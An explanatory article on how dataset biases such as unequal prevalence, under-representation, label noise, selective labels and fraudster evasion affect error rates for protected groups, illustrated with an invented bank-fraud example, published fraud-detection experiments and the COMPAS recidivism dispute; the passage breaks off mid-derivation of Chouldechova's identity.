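# Kinds of Data Bias Affecting Protected Groups: Prevalence Differences, Under-representation, Label Noise, Selective Labels and Adversarial Evasion

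## The conditions defined on one small dataset

In research on fair machine learning, bias in a dataset is a statistical relation between a protected attribute, such as age, sex or race, and the rest of the data. Banks, hospitals, employers and courts train models on records of past cases and use the models to help decide new ones. Where the records differ between groups, the model's mistakes may fall more heavily on one group. Several kinds of difference can arise, and they call for different remedies. An outcome may really be more common in one group. The group may hardly appear in the records. Clerks may have labelled its members wrongly, or nobody may have learned the right label. People with a reason to escape a model may also change their behaviour once it is running.

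A small invented dataset is enough to define all of these conditions exactly. A bank has records of 10,000 people who applied online for an account, with one row per person. Each row contains features X, the facts available when the person applied. To keep the arithmetic easy, the only feature is whether the applicant's e-mail address looks fake. Each row also has a label Y, which is 1 if the application turned out to be fraudulent and 0 if it was honest. The dataset is called labelled because it includes this column. The last column is the protected attribute G. A protected group consists of people who share an attribute on which unequal treatment is a legal or moral concern. Here the attribute is age, with applicants aged 50 or under in group a and those over 50 in group b.

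Group a has 8,000 applicants and 80 frauds. Group b has 2,000 applicants and 40 frauds. The prevalence of fraud, written P(Y=1 | G) and read "the probability that Y is 1, given the group", is therefore 1% in group a and 2% in group b. These proportions are close to life. Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022), in *Turning the Tables*, report roughly the same split and the same two fraud rates in a real bank's records, again with the over-50s as the smaller group. Their guess at the reason is that banks give older customers larger lines of credit, so an older identity is worth more to a thief. (A fraudster in group b need not be over 50, only claim to be. The honest people in group b really are.)

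A classifier is a rule that takes the features of a new case and returns a prediction, written Ŷ. In supervised learning, a program finds the rule by fitting it to labelled examples. Suppose the bank's rule flags as fraud any applicant whose address looks fake, and that in both groups, half of the fraudulent applicants and 5% of the honest ones have such an address.

### Error rates and fairness measures

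| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 80 | 40 |
| Frauds flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Honest applicants | 7,920 | 1,960 |
| Honest applicants flagged | 396 | 98 |
| True positive rate | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 9.2% | 16.9% |
| Share of group flagged | 5.45% | 5.9% |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest applicants whom the rule flags, which is 98 out of 1,960 in group b. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of frauds that the rule misses, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share that it catches, so the FNR and TPR add up to 100%. Precision is the share of flagged people who are frauds, which is 20 out of 118 in group b. An honest person cannot open an account after a false positive, and the bank bears the loss when a false negative lets a thief open one.

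Each of the common fairness measures requires one or two of these figures to match across groups. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, call equal false positive rates predictive equality (P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, G=a) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, G=b)). Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined equal opportunity as equal true positive rates, and equalized odds as equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Demographic parity requires the classifier to give the positive prediction to the same share of each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro criticized it, partly because it rules out a perfect classifier whenever prevalence differs. For example, a perfect fraud detector would violate demographic parity here because it would flag 1% of group a and 2% of group b.

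In their paper, the positive label is the outcome people want, such as repaying a loan, so equal opportunity protects applicants who would repay. When the positive label is fraud, equal opportunity means catching the same share of fraud in each group, and predictive equality is the measure that protects honest applicants.

The bank's rule satisfies equalized odds, misses demographic parity by less than half a percentage point, and has nearly twice the precision in group b. Two formulas from Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, account for the pattern. With p for a group's prevalence,

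share flagged = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

precision = (p × TPR) / (share flagged)

Each error rate is calculated only among people with the same true label, so it does not depend on the prevalence p. The share flagged and the precision both change with p, even when the classifier stays the same.

### Three conditions and two extensions

The taxonomy that follows is the work of Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, who also injected each condition into real account-opening records to see what it did. (Other classifications go by the cause of a bias, or by the stage of development at which it enters.) Their general definition is broad. Data are biased with respect to G whenever

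P(X, Y) ≠ P(X, Y | G),

that is, whenever knowing a person's group changes what one should expect of the features, the label or both. By "≠" they mean a statistically significant difference. The chain rule of probability shows where such a difference can sit:

P(G, X, Y) = P(G) × P(Y | G) × P(X | Y, G).

From left to right, the factors give the size of each group, how common fraud is within it, and what its fraudulent and honest applicants look like. The product of the last two can also be written as P(X | G) × P(Y | X, G). Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, choose between the two forms according to whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label. The first form suits fraud, since the intention to steal comes before the fake address.

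**Prevalence disparity** means that P(Y) ≠ P(Y | G). The bank's data meet this condition from the start, because the fraud rate is 1.2% overall, 1% in group a and 2% in group b.

How a difference in prevalence affects the error rates depends on the classifier. Pfohl and colleagues show that if the groups differ only in prevalence and the model uses only X, the error rates are equal across groups, however good or bad the model is. Suppose the bank flags anyone whose estimated probability of fraud exceeds 10%. A model that doesn't use age estimates that probability at 10.8% for applicants with a fake-looking address (60 frauds among 554 applicants) and flags them all, which is the rule in the table. A model that also uses age estimates 9.2% for those in group a and 16.9% for those in group b, so it flags nobody under 51 and the same 118 older people as before. With the same data and threshold,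 the false positive rates are now 0% for group a and 5% for group b, and the false negative rates are 100% and 50%.

This is why "bias" is read here as a potential for unfairness. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, a companion paper by Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), states that a classifier trained on biased data could be unfair but need not be. Unequal errors don't prove unfair treatment either. The age-aware model's estimates are correct for both groups, and Pfohl and colleagues argue that models which predict as well as possible for every group will generally perform unequally across groups that differ. Whether a bank may refuse only older customers on the basis of the model's estimates is a legal and moral question that counting errors cannot answer.

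Equal figures do not show that a classifier is fair either. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that if the features of two groups have different distributions, a classifier that meets every criterion on a finite list still fails some other criterion. They count roughly any comparison of averages between the groups as a criterion, so many of these failures would not matter to anyone. Still, the result means that no finite list of criteria is enough to certify a model as fair.

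A model can still depend on age after the age column is deleted, because other features may be proxies, meaning that they predict the group, alone or in combination. Year of graduation, for example, would reveal age almost completely. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measure the strength of proxies by training a second classifier to predict G from X and taking its AUC, the chance that it scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The e-mail feature has an AUC of 0.502.

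**Class-conditional disparity**, P(X | Y) ≠ P(X | Y, G), means that people with the same true label have different features in different groups. In Pombal and colleagues' example, fraudsters who pose as older people rely on fake addresses, so the address is a better clue to fraud in the older group. Suppose that 32 of group b's 40 frauds involve a fake address, instead of 20. The rule then misses 20% of the frauds in group b and 50% in group a, although prevalence is unchanged. Overall, it catches 72 of the 120 frauds, or 60%, which is not the rate in either group.

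This condition has no standard name. Pfohl and colleagues call it presentation shift, and use the term only when prevalence is equal. Jesus and colleagues call it separability disparity, but the formula they give is the general definition of bias, which would also cover prevalence disparity.

These two conditions cover every way the features and the true label can depend on the group, because if P(Y | G) and P(X | Y, G) are the same in both groups, so is their product, P(X, Y | G). Any other problem must come from differences between the truth and what was recorded.

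**Noisy labels** are that gap. Write Y* for the label in the bank's files and keep Y for the truth. The condition is

P(Y* | X, G) ≠ P(Y | X, G).

Label noise creates its own dependence on G only when it is group-dependent, meaning that the error rate differs between groups. If the bank mislabelled one honest applicant in a hundred in each group, and the groups were otherwise alike, Y* would be as independent of G as Y is. Pombal and colleagues' statement that all three conditions imply dependence on G is therefore too strong for this one. Group-dependent noise is called label bias when the errors for a group also run systematically in one direction.

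*The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (2024) later restated the taxonomy and defined noisy labels as P(Y | X) ≠ P(Y | X, G), which is a different condition because it leaves out the recorded label. In the bank's original data, the chance of fraud given a fake-looking address is 10.8% overall, 9.2% in group a and 16.9% in group b. Under the restated formula, this difference in prevalence would count as label noise even though every label is correct.

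Pombal and colleagues add two "extensions", properties that can affect fairness without making X or Y depend on G. **Group-size disparity** is P(G=g) ≠ 1/N, where N is the number of groups. With two groups, any uneven split counts. Such a split doesn't imply dependence. If a weighted coin assigned each row to group a 99% of the time, group b would be very small, but group membership would still be unrelated to anybody's address or honesty. The definition of bias compares what happens inside the groups and doesn't include P(G).

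**Train-test disparity** means that the conditions in the training data differ from those in the data where the bank tests or uses the model. The training data may have none of the conditions above, with X and Y independent of G, while the data on next year's applicants has some of them. Inspecting the training data alone therefore cannot reveal the disparity. Researchers usually name such changes after the factor that changes. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) calls a change in P(G) a demographic shift and a change in P(Y) a label shift.

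### One change at a time

Return to the original 10,000 applicants and alter only group b.

Keeping only 200 of group b's 2,000 applicants, at the same fraud rate, leaves 4 frauds and 196 honest people. P(G=b) drops from 20% to 2.4%, and the other two factors don't change. Whether this is under-representation depends on the population the dataset is meant to represent. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) defines the corresponding bias as a divergence from a reference population, and the same test works for a bank. If a fifth of future applicants will be over 50, the reduced dataset under-represents them. If the bank is in a university town where 2.4% of applicants are over 50, it does not, although the groups are just as unequal in size. Ceccon and colleagues express the cut as an under-representation factor, one minus the share of the group retained, which is 0.9 here.

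Having only 4 frauds limits what anyone can learn about group b. If the rule catches each fraud with probability one half, its measured true positive rate on 40 frauds will typically be within about 8 points of 50%. On 4 frauds the typical error is 25 points, and one time in eight the rule will catch all of them or none. The prevalence disparity also becomes doubtful, because a group of 200 with a true fraud rate of 1% would produce four or more frauds about one time in seven. By the significance standard in the taxonomy, the bank could no longer say that the groups differ.

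Now suppose the 2,000 applicants in group b are restored and 40 honest ones are recorded as frauds. Recorded prevalence in the group is 4%, but true prevalence is still 2%. The applicants and their addresses are the same, so P(G), P(Y | G) and P(X | Y, G) do not change. The change is in a further factor, P(Y* | X, Y, G), which describes how labels are recorded. About 2% of the honest people in group b now have the wrong label.

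The effect on the bank's measurements depends on which 40 honest people were mislabeled. If the errors fall at random, so that 2 of the 40 have fake-looking addresses, the rule catches 22 of the 80 recorded frauds in group b, and its true positive rate appears to be 27.5% when it is really 50%. If instead a reviewer was suspicious of fake-looking addresses, and all 40 come from the 98 honest people who have one, the rule appears to catch 60 of the 80, or 75%, with a false positive rate of 3% instead of the true 5%. Recorded prevalence is 4% in both cases. Even if the bank knew exactly how many labels were wrong, it would not know whether its classifier was better or worse than it looked.

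The direction of the label error also matters. Ceccon and colleagues simulate label bias by turning positive labels into negative ones for the disadvantaged group. This harms the group because the positive label in their datasets is mostly the desirable one, such as good credit. When the positive label is fraud, the harmful flip is from 0 to 1. Flips from 1 to 0 can hide a real disparity. If 20 of group b's 40 frauds are recorded as honest, both groups have a recorded prevalence of 1%.

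The other two changes, selective labels and adversarial evasion, are processes that produce the conditions above over time, and Pombal and colleagues treat them that way in the companion paper.

Labels are selective when the true outcome is known only for people who received a particular decision. Suppose the bank blocks 100 of the 118 people in group b with fake-looking addresses. On average 17 of them are frauds and 83 are honest, but their accounts never open, so nobody finds out which are which. The population of applicants has not changed, but the bank sees P(X, Y | G) only for the people it let through, and in that data both of the inner factors are wrong for group b. Prevalence is 23 frauds in 1,900, or 1.2%, and only 3 of the 23 frauds have a fake-looking address, which makes the address seem a poor clue.

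The bank might prefer to fill in the missing labels. Reusing past predictions as labels is common practice in fraud detection, according to Pombal and colleagues, so suppose that it enters all 100 as frauds. Group b then shows 123 frauds in 2,000, a prevalence of 6.15%, and 83 of the labels are false. So the same 100 missing labels can push the apparent fraud rate well below the true 2% or to three times as high, depending on a choice that may look like routine data cleaning. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, give the general formula for a gap in prevalence:

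observed gap = true gap + (r × ε for group b) − (r × ε for group a),

where r is the share of a group that the decision-maker rejects and ε is the average excess of the filled-in labels over the true ones among those rejected. With nobody blocked in group a, the bank's error is 0.05 × 0.83, or 4.15 percentage points, on top of a true gap of 1 point. The trouble is that ε depends on the very labels the bank never saw. Leaving the blocked people out is no escape: Valdrighi and colleagues also prove that a gap of zero among the accepted does not guarantee a gap of zero in the population.

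The last condition, adversarial evasion, drops the earlier changes and has the frauds in group b change their features after the bank has trained its model. They discover that fake-looking addresses get them caught and switch to ordinary ones, until only 4 of the 40 still use a fake. P(X=1 | Y=1, G=b), the share of group b's frauds with a fake-looking address, falls from 50% to 10%, and every other factor stays the same. The new applications have a class-conditional disparity that the training data lacked, so there is also a train-test disparity. The false negative rate rises to 90% in group b, compared with 50% in group a. The false positive rate remains 5% in both groups, so a bank that monitored only predictive equality would not notice the change. The bank still turns away 98 honest people over 50, but it now stops 4 frauds in that group instead of 20.

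## Bank-account fraud: each condition injected into the same data

In 2022 Pombal and colleagues ran roughly the same experiment as in the last section, but on a real bank's records instead of invented ones. They introduced one condition at a time and trained new models after each change. The records covered eight months of applications through a large European bank's online portal, more than 500,000 in total, about 1% of them fraudulent. They trained the models on the first six months and tested them on the last two, because a bank also has to judge new applicants using data from earlier ones.

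### How the injection worked

Real records contain several biases at once, and these can't be removed one at a time. Pombal and colleagues therefore left the real columns unchanged and added synthetic ones. One of these was always the protected attribute G, which put each applicant in group a or group b more or less at random, with set probabilities. The groups differ only in size if the probabilities are the same for every applicant, but one group has more fraud if they depend on the fraud label. (Below, group b is always the smaller group, or the one with more fraud, harder cases or altered labels. The paper mostly calls it A.) The researchers made ten random versions of the dataset for each condition to show the effect of chance.

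They trained six kinds of model on every version. Logistic regression adds up weighted features into a score. A decision tree classifies cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a random forest averages many such trees, each grown with some randomness. XGBoost and LightGBM build trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The sixth was a small neural network. They ran each algorithm with 50 random hyperparameter settings (choices such as the number of trees), both with and without access to G. None had a fairness constraint.

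Pombal and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it flagged 5% of honest applicants overall, then measured the share of fraud it caught. Accuracy would be a poor measure here, because a model that flags nobody is right 99% of the time. The business imposed the 5% ceiling because wrongly refused customers may leave. Since the overall rate is fixed, fewer false positives in one group mean more in the other.

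The two measures of fairness are the ratio of the groups' FPRs and the ratio of their FNRs. A ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 counts as fair. These limits follow the "80% rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which compares hiring rates. The rule can be strict for small error rates. A model that misses 5% of fraud in one group and 10% in the other has an FNR ratio of 0.5 and fails, although its true positive rates of 95% and 90% would pass. The published comparison uses only the setting that caught the most fraud on each version of the data, on the reasoning that a bank would deploy that one.

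### A small group with nothing else different

The first experiment compared an even split between the two groups with 90/10 and 99/1 splits. Group membership was unrelated to the features or the label. The models were fair on average at every split, but at 99/1 the results varied widely between versions of the data, and some of the best-performing models were unfair to one group or the other.

A rough calculation shows how much of this could be due to chance. If the two test months contain a quarter of the applications, a 1% group has about 1,250 people in the test data, about 12 of whom are fraudsters. A model that misses half of all fraud would miss 6 of those 12 on average, and its FNR ratio stays within the limits only if it misses 5, 6 or 7. Chance alone puts the ratio outside the limits about 39% of the time, so at least one of ten versions will almost certainly fail. The FPR varies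 less because it is calculated from more than 1,200 honest people, and by the same calculation it fails about 7% of the time.

Measurement error may not explain all of the variation. The training months would contain only about 37 frauds from the small group, and chance could easily make that 31 or 43. A model with access to G may then learn this chance difference as a real difference in prevalence and use it in its predictions. Pombal and colleagues warn that researchers who look only at average fairness overlook both problems. More test data would settle whether a model is unfair, but it would not correct a model that had learned from a chance difference.

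Equalizing prevalence corrects nothing in this case, and hiding G can only stop a model from learning the chance pattern. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) supports the average result with a different, wholly synthetic dataset. Randomly removing members of one group had no effect on the fairness metrics or overall performance, except in degenerate cases. The mitigation techniques therefore had no effect either. Both studies shrink a group whose members otherwise resemble everyone else. Real minorities often differ in their features too, and a model may then lack the examples of them it needs.

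### More fraud in one group

The second set of experiments gave group b two or four times the fraud rate of group a. Pombal and colleagues hypothesized that groups with more fraud have higher error rates, but the results supported this for only one of the two types of error. Which group was worse off therefore depends on the type counted. Group b had a higher false positive rate (FPR), meaning its honest people were refused more often, but a lower false negative rate (FNR), meaning its fraudsters went undetected less often.

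This happens for the same reason that the age-aware bank flagged only older customers. A model that uses G as an input gives the same application a higher score when it comes from group b, so it flags more of that group's frauds and more of its honest applicants.

Pombal and colleagues take the opposite movements of the two error rates as a sign that the classifier is uncalibrated for the group, meaning that its scores don't match the group's actual rate of fraud. That inference is doubtful because the age-aware model in the last section had the same pattern of errors, yet gave correct probabilities for both groups. The next section also presents a general identity linking prevalence to error rates, which implies that FPRs and FNRs can't both be equal across groups when precision is equal but prevalence differs.

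Hiding G from the model balanced the error rates, and so did equalizing prevalence in the training data. In either case the model has no basis for scoring the two groups differently. The researchers also tested versions in which the gap existed only in the training data or only in the test data, to see whether a biased training set was enough to cause unfairness. A model trained with the gap would be expected to keep scoring group b as riskier even when the test data has no difference in fraud. Without the gap in training, the model would not have learned to score the groups differently, even if the test data contains one.

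Hiding G worked largely because of how the experiment was designed. The invented attribute depended only on the fraud label, so honest members of the two groups had the same mix of e-mail addresses, incomes and other features, as did fraudsters in the two groups. No feature could serve as a proxy for the group except by predicting fraud. Pfohl and colleagues showed that models without access to the group have equal error rates when only prevalence differs, so hiding G was certain to equalize the error rates here, apart from sampling error. Real age, however, has other proxies, such as income and employment. Feedzai's *CRAI Keynote Responsible AI the TRUST Framework* (2025) argues that eliminating protected attributes makes the problem worse, because the bank can then no longer measure the bias.

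### Fraud that is harder to spot in one group

To create class-conditional disparity, the researchers kept the groups equal in size and fraud rate and added two numerical columns. They drew the values from a different two-dimensional normal distribution for each combination of group and label. In group a, honest and fraudulent applicants formed separate clusters, so the new columns could be used to tell them apart, but in group b the clusters overlapped.

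This time both error rates were worse for group b. Its frauds were missed more often, as expected, but its honest members were also refused more often. In effect, they were refused because fraudsters posing as members of their group were skilled at evading detection. Equalizing prevalence did not help because prevalence was already equal, and hiding G widened the gap in false positives.

Pombal and colleagues only briefly explain the extra refusals and the failure of hiding G. They attribute both to precision, because the models classify group a better and so a larger share of the people they flag in group b are honest. An invented example gives a fuller explanation. Suppose the two groups are equal in size and 1% of applicants in each are fraudulent. In both groups, 50% of frauds and 7% of honest applicants have a fake-looking e-mail address. A second clue appears in 80% of group a's frauds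 and 1% of its honest applicants. In group b it appears in 9% of frauds and 9% of honest applicants, so it doesn't help distinguish them. The bank flags the most suspicious applications first and stops when it has flagged 5% of all honest applicants.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| FPR, model sees the group | 3% | 7% |
| FNR, model sees the group | 17% | 50% |
| FPR, group hidden | 1% | 9% |
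| FNR, group hidden | 20% | 91% |

A model with access to group membership starts by flagging everyone in group a who has the second clue. Among the remaining people with fake-looking addresses, the chance of fraud is 6.7% in group b but only 1.4% in group a, because most real frauds in group a would have shown the second clue. Nothing clears people in group b in the same way, so most of the allowed false positives fall in that group.

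When the group is hidden, the model cannot account for the second clue being meaningless in group b. Averaged over everybody, that clue alone indicates a 4.6% chance of fraud and a fake-looking address alone indicates 4.0%, so the model flags people with the second clue until it reaches the number it may flag. In group b, the people with that clue are in effect a random 9% of the group, so the model refuses more honest people there than before and catches almost none of the fraud. This happens because the model needed G to interpret the other features correctly. That cause is general, although the size of the change depends on the invented numbers.

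### Labels flipped at random

The last experiments altered the training labels and left the test labels correct. Both groups began with the same fraud rate. The researchers then relabelled randomly chosen honest applicants in group b as frauds until its recorded fraud rate was double that of group a. At a true rate of 1%, this means relabelling about one in a hundred of the group's honest applicants. In the test data, group b had a higher FPR than group a, and the disparity was larger than when group b's true fraud rate was double.

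Doubling a group's recorded fraud rate with false labels does more damage than doubling its real fraud rate, because random false labels raise the apparent risk of low-risk applicants much more. When real fraud doubles, each applicant's odds of fraud double, so someone with a spotless application and a 0.2% chance of fraud rises to 0.4%. Random false labels add about one percentage point for everyone in the group, which raises the same person to 1.2%, above the average for all applicants. Half of the recorded frauds in group b were also honest people, so precision was lower in that group, whereas it stayed roughly balanced between groups when the extra fraud was real.

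A bank would have trouble noticing this from its own files. In a similar experiment in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, the predictor for the affected group stayed calibrated against the biased labels, so a bank that compared predicted with recorded fraud rates would find that they matched.

Hiding G should help here, for a reason that takes one line of algebra. Write p(x) for the true chance of fraud given features x, and ε for the share of group b's honest applicants with a false label. With equal groups and no access to G, a model trained on the recorded labels estimates

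P(Y*=1 | X=x) = p(x) + (1 − p(x)) × ε/2,

which rises whenever p(x) rises. The false labels inflate the scores without changing anyone's place in the ranking, and a threshold that flags 5% of honest applicants picks out the same people as before. This holds only because the errors are random with respect to the features. Equalizing the recorded fraud rates by resampling would be a weaker remedy, since half of the remaining "frauds" in group b would still be honest people.

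Pombal and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. Group b truly had twice the fraud rate of group a, and they relabelled some of its frauds as honest until the recorded rates matched. Models trained on these labels tended to satisfy both predictive equality and equal opportunity, because G no longer helped predict recorded fraud. Relabelling is therefore another way of equalizing recorded prevalence. They describe it as a naive form of label massaging, a family of methods that deliberately change training labels to make a model fairer. The drawback is that the model doesn't account for a real difference in risk.

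They meant the first of these experiments to imitate selective labels in a bank that records everyone it blocks as a fraud. The imitation is loose, because banks block people who look suspicious, while random flips mostly affect people who don't. In the companion paper, Pombal and colleagues let the model's own mistakes feed back into its training data, which is closer to practice.

### Whether to blame the data or the model

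Some researchers in fair machine learning blame unfair predictions on the data and try to repair the training records, while others blame the model and change its training objective or thresholds. Pombal and colleagues argue that unfairness arises from the data and the model together. Their best example is the random forest, which was the most robust algorithm in terms of fairness in the other experiments but became the most unfair and most volatile under class-conditional disparity.

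The paper doesn't explain the reversal. One possible reason is that each split in a random forest typically considers only a random selection of the columns, so a single column such as G is often unavailable and has less influence. This protects group b when G itself is the problem, but it is a handicap when the problem is in the other features and the model needs G to interpret them.

Logistic regression's FPRs were more balanced under the prevalence gap than under class-conditional disparity, while the other algorithms showed the opposite. This may be because logistic regression gives each feature one weight for everybody. It cannot represent a feature that is informative in group a but not in group b unless someone adds a column combining that feature with group, so including G on its own does not help it much.

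The experiments with hidden attributes are perhaps stronger evidence for the argument than the rankings are. With the prevalence gap, the same records gave unequal error rates when the model had access to G and balanced ones when it did not, so the data alone cannot have determined the outcome. The data did constrain it, since all the algorithms erred in the same direction under the prevalence gap, though by different amounts.

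The evidence for the rankings is limited. Pombal and colleagues used one bank's data, with ten versions per condition, and presented the work at a workshop on machine learning in finance. Two of the six algorithms also added little to the comparison, because XGBoost's results were identical to LightGBM's and the single decision tree caught too little fraud to be worth plotting. The mechanisms for prevalence and random label errors follow from probability theory and should hold elsewhere, but the poor performance of random forests might not.

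### The public Bank Account Fraud datasets

Other researchers could not check any of this because the bank's records were confidential. Later in 2022, Jesus and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the first, released the Bank Account Fraud suite, six synthetic datasets of a million applications each. They selected 30 features of the original data, added random noise for privacy, and trained a generative adversarial network, a type of neural network that learns to imitate its training data. They drew all six datasets from this one network. The imitation is imperfect, since at a 5% FPR a model could catch 75.4% of the fraud in the original data but only about 55% in the generated data.

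The protected attribute is again age, divided at 50, with the older applicants in group b.

| Dataset | Group sizes (a / b) | Fraud rates (a / b) | Further change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 77% / 23% | 0.9% / 1.8% | None |
| Variant I | 90% / 10% | 1.1% / 1.1% | None |
| Variant II | 50% / 50% | 0.4% / 1.9% | None |
| Variant III | 50% / 50% | 1.1% / 1.1% | Two added columns make fraud easier to spot in group a |
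| Variant IV | 50% / 50% | 0.3% / 1.7% | Both rates become 1.5% in the last two months |

A fifth variant has the helpful columns of Variant III in the training months only, to imitate fraudsters who adapt.

Jesus and colleagues trained LightGBM with 100 settings on each dataset. On the base data, the models that caught the most fraud had a false positive rate (FPR) ratio of about 0.3 (the lower group's rate divided by the higher's). With 5% of honest applicants flagged overall, these models would refuse roughly 11% of honest applicants in the older group and 3% in the younger. Since nothing had been injected into the base data, this disparity came from the bank's own records by way of the generator.

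Many models were fairer on Variant I, where the fraud rates are equal, although their results varied more, as expected with a smaller minority. Surprisingly, the models were about as unfair on Variant II as on the base data, even though the older group's fraud rate is about five times the younger group's in Variant II and twice in the base data. On Variant III they detected more fraud at a similar level of fairness. They detected less on Variant IV than on Variant II because they had learned to treat age as a sign of fraud, which it no longer was in the last two months.

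Jesus and colleagues don't explain the Variant II result. If prevalence were the main cause of the disparity, a fivefold gap should have produced a much lower ratio. Honest older applicants may resemble fraudsters in other respects, such as housing or employment, and these similarities may already account for much of the disparity in the base data. All the variants would then share them, because they come from the same generator.

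The variants can't settle the question, because both Variant I and Variant II change the group sizes along with the fraud rates. Jesus and colleagues also did not repeat their runs with different random seeds, so they did not measure the uncertainty that Pombal and colleagues had warned about. The runs do confirm, on data with a real attribute, that rankings are unstable, since the settings that performed best on the base data were not necessarily the best on the variants.

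### Later work on the same datasets

Two papers from 2026 still use the suite's base dataset. *Selection-Aware Certification of Client-Constrained Fraud Rule Portfolios Under Synthetic Distribution Shift* tests simple fraud rules on it under a 5% cap on false positives, but does not examine fairness. The rules caught less than 1% of the fraud. *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* compares neural networks on fairness, dividing age into nine groups instead of two.

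*GFLC* (2025), a study of how to correct wrong labels, adds label noise to Variant II. The results varied little between correction methods or noise levels, which the study attributes to the small number of frauds and hence of mislabelled cases. This is a practical drawback of using fraud data to study label noise, because when only one row in a hundred is positive, even a high error rate among the positives changes few rows.

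Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues (2025) check the age disparity most directly in *Fair for a few*. They trained standard classifiers on the base data, then divided the percentage of older applicants flagged by the percentage of younger applicants flagged. A ratio of 1 would be demographic parity. Logistic regression had a ratio of 53, but it flagged so few people, probably fewer than twenty out of 100,000, that the ratio means little. Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, had a ratio of 15.7 and caught 34% of the fraud. Its other scores imply that it flagged about two-thirds of older applicants.

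Yalcin and colleagues then rebalanced the training data so that each group made up half of it and half of each group was fraudulent, and the ratios fell to about 1.2. This drop may not show that equalizing prevalence in the training data works, because the test data seem to have been rebalanced too. They describe the test data as unchanged, but logistic regression has a precision of 77%, a recall (true positive rate) of 76% and an accuracy of 76%. On data with 1.1% fraud, such precision and recall would give an accuracy above 99%. If the test data were rebalanced, even a perfect classifier would have a ratio of exactly 1, because half of each group would really be fraudulent.

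Their older group is also much smaller than the one in the suite's description, at 4.3% of applicants instead of 23%, and its fraud rate is about three and a half times the younger group's instead of twice. This is probably because the public data record age only by decade. Everyone in their fifties has the value 50, so a researcher who splits the data at 50 has to put all of them in the older group or all of them in the younger one.

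## Recidivism scores in Broward County: groups with different outcome rates

In the fraud experiments, the group with more fraud had more false positives and fewer missed frauds. Criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, are the standard real-world example of this pattern. Most people booked into the county's jail answered a questionnaire, and a program called COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) turned the answers into risk scores from 1 to 10. The county used the scores mainly in deciding whom to release before trial. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, told practitioners that the recidivism score predicts a new misdemeanor or felony within two years. It labelled scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

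In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants. Its article *Machine Bias* reported that 61% of the people scored as likely to reoffend were arrested again within two years, counting offences as minor as driving with an expired license. A companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), explained the method. ProPublica obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them to court records. It defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date, and counted a medium or high score as a prediction of recidivism.

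| | White defendants (group a) | Black defendants (group b) |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 2,454 | 3,696 |
| New arrest within two years | 966 (39.4%) | 1,901 (51.4%) |
| Rated medium or high risk | 854 (34.8%) | 2,174 (58.8%) |
| False positive rate | 23.5% | 44.8% |
| False negative rate | 47.7% | 28.0% |
| Precision | 59.1% | 63.0% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a medium or high COMPAS score. Northpointe replied in July 2016 that the score was equally informative about both groups, with similar precision and AUC. Flores and colleagues, who also criticized ProPublica's analysis, found that COMPAS was calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffend equally often. ProPublica answered that Northpointe was judging the score from the viewpoint of its customers, mainly judges, and that it looks very different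 to a defendant wrongly marked as a future criminal.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calculated how differences in error rates could affect sentencing. Suppose a court gives everyone with a low score the minimum sentence and everyone else the maximum. Among people who would not reoffend, the gap between the two groups' average sentences equals the gap in their false positive rates times the difference between the maximum and minimum sentences. If that difference is one year, Black non-reoffenders would serve about 2.6 months more than white non-reoffenders, and Black reoffenders about 2.4 months more than white reoffenders. This assumes that a high score brings a penalty. When a score is used to direct help to people at high risk, a false positive may be a benefit.

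The gap doesn't depend on ProPublica's choice of cutoff, since Chouldechova also found a large imbalance when counting only scores above 7 as high risk, as some critics preferred. Criminal history explains part of the gap. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge.

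The data had errors, however. Larson and colleagues matched people to court records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a sample of 400 cases. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) describes a larger problem. ProPublica dropped people it could not follow for two full years, unless they already had a new arrest. Correcting this lowers the recidivism rate in the whole dataset from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change, but if they are held constant, precision drops from 61% to about 52%.

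### Chouldechova's identity

ProPublica and Northpointe calculated different measures from the same table, and Chouldechova proved that the two measures had to conflict. The proof needs only the four counts of a confusion table for a group of n people with prevalence p: true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN).

- The group has p × n reoffenders and the score flags all but a share FNR of them, so TP = p × n × (1 − FNR).
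- Precision is TP / (TP + FP), so FP = TP × (1 − precision) / precision.
- The group has (1 − p) × n non-reoffenders, so FPR = FP / ((1 − p) × n).

Putting the first two lines into the third, n cancels:

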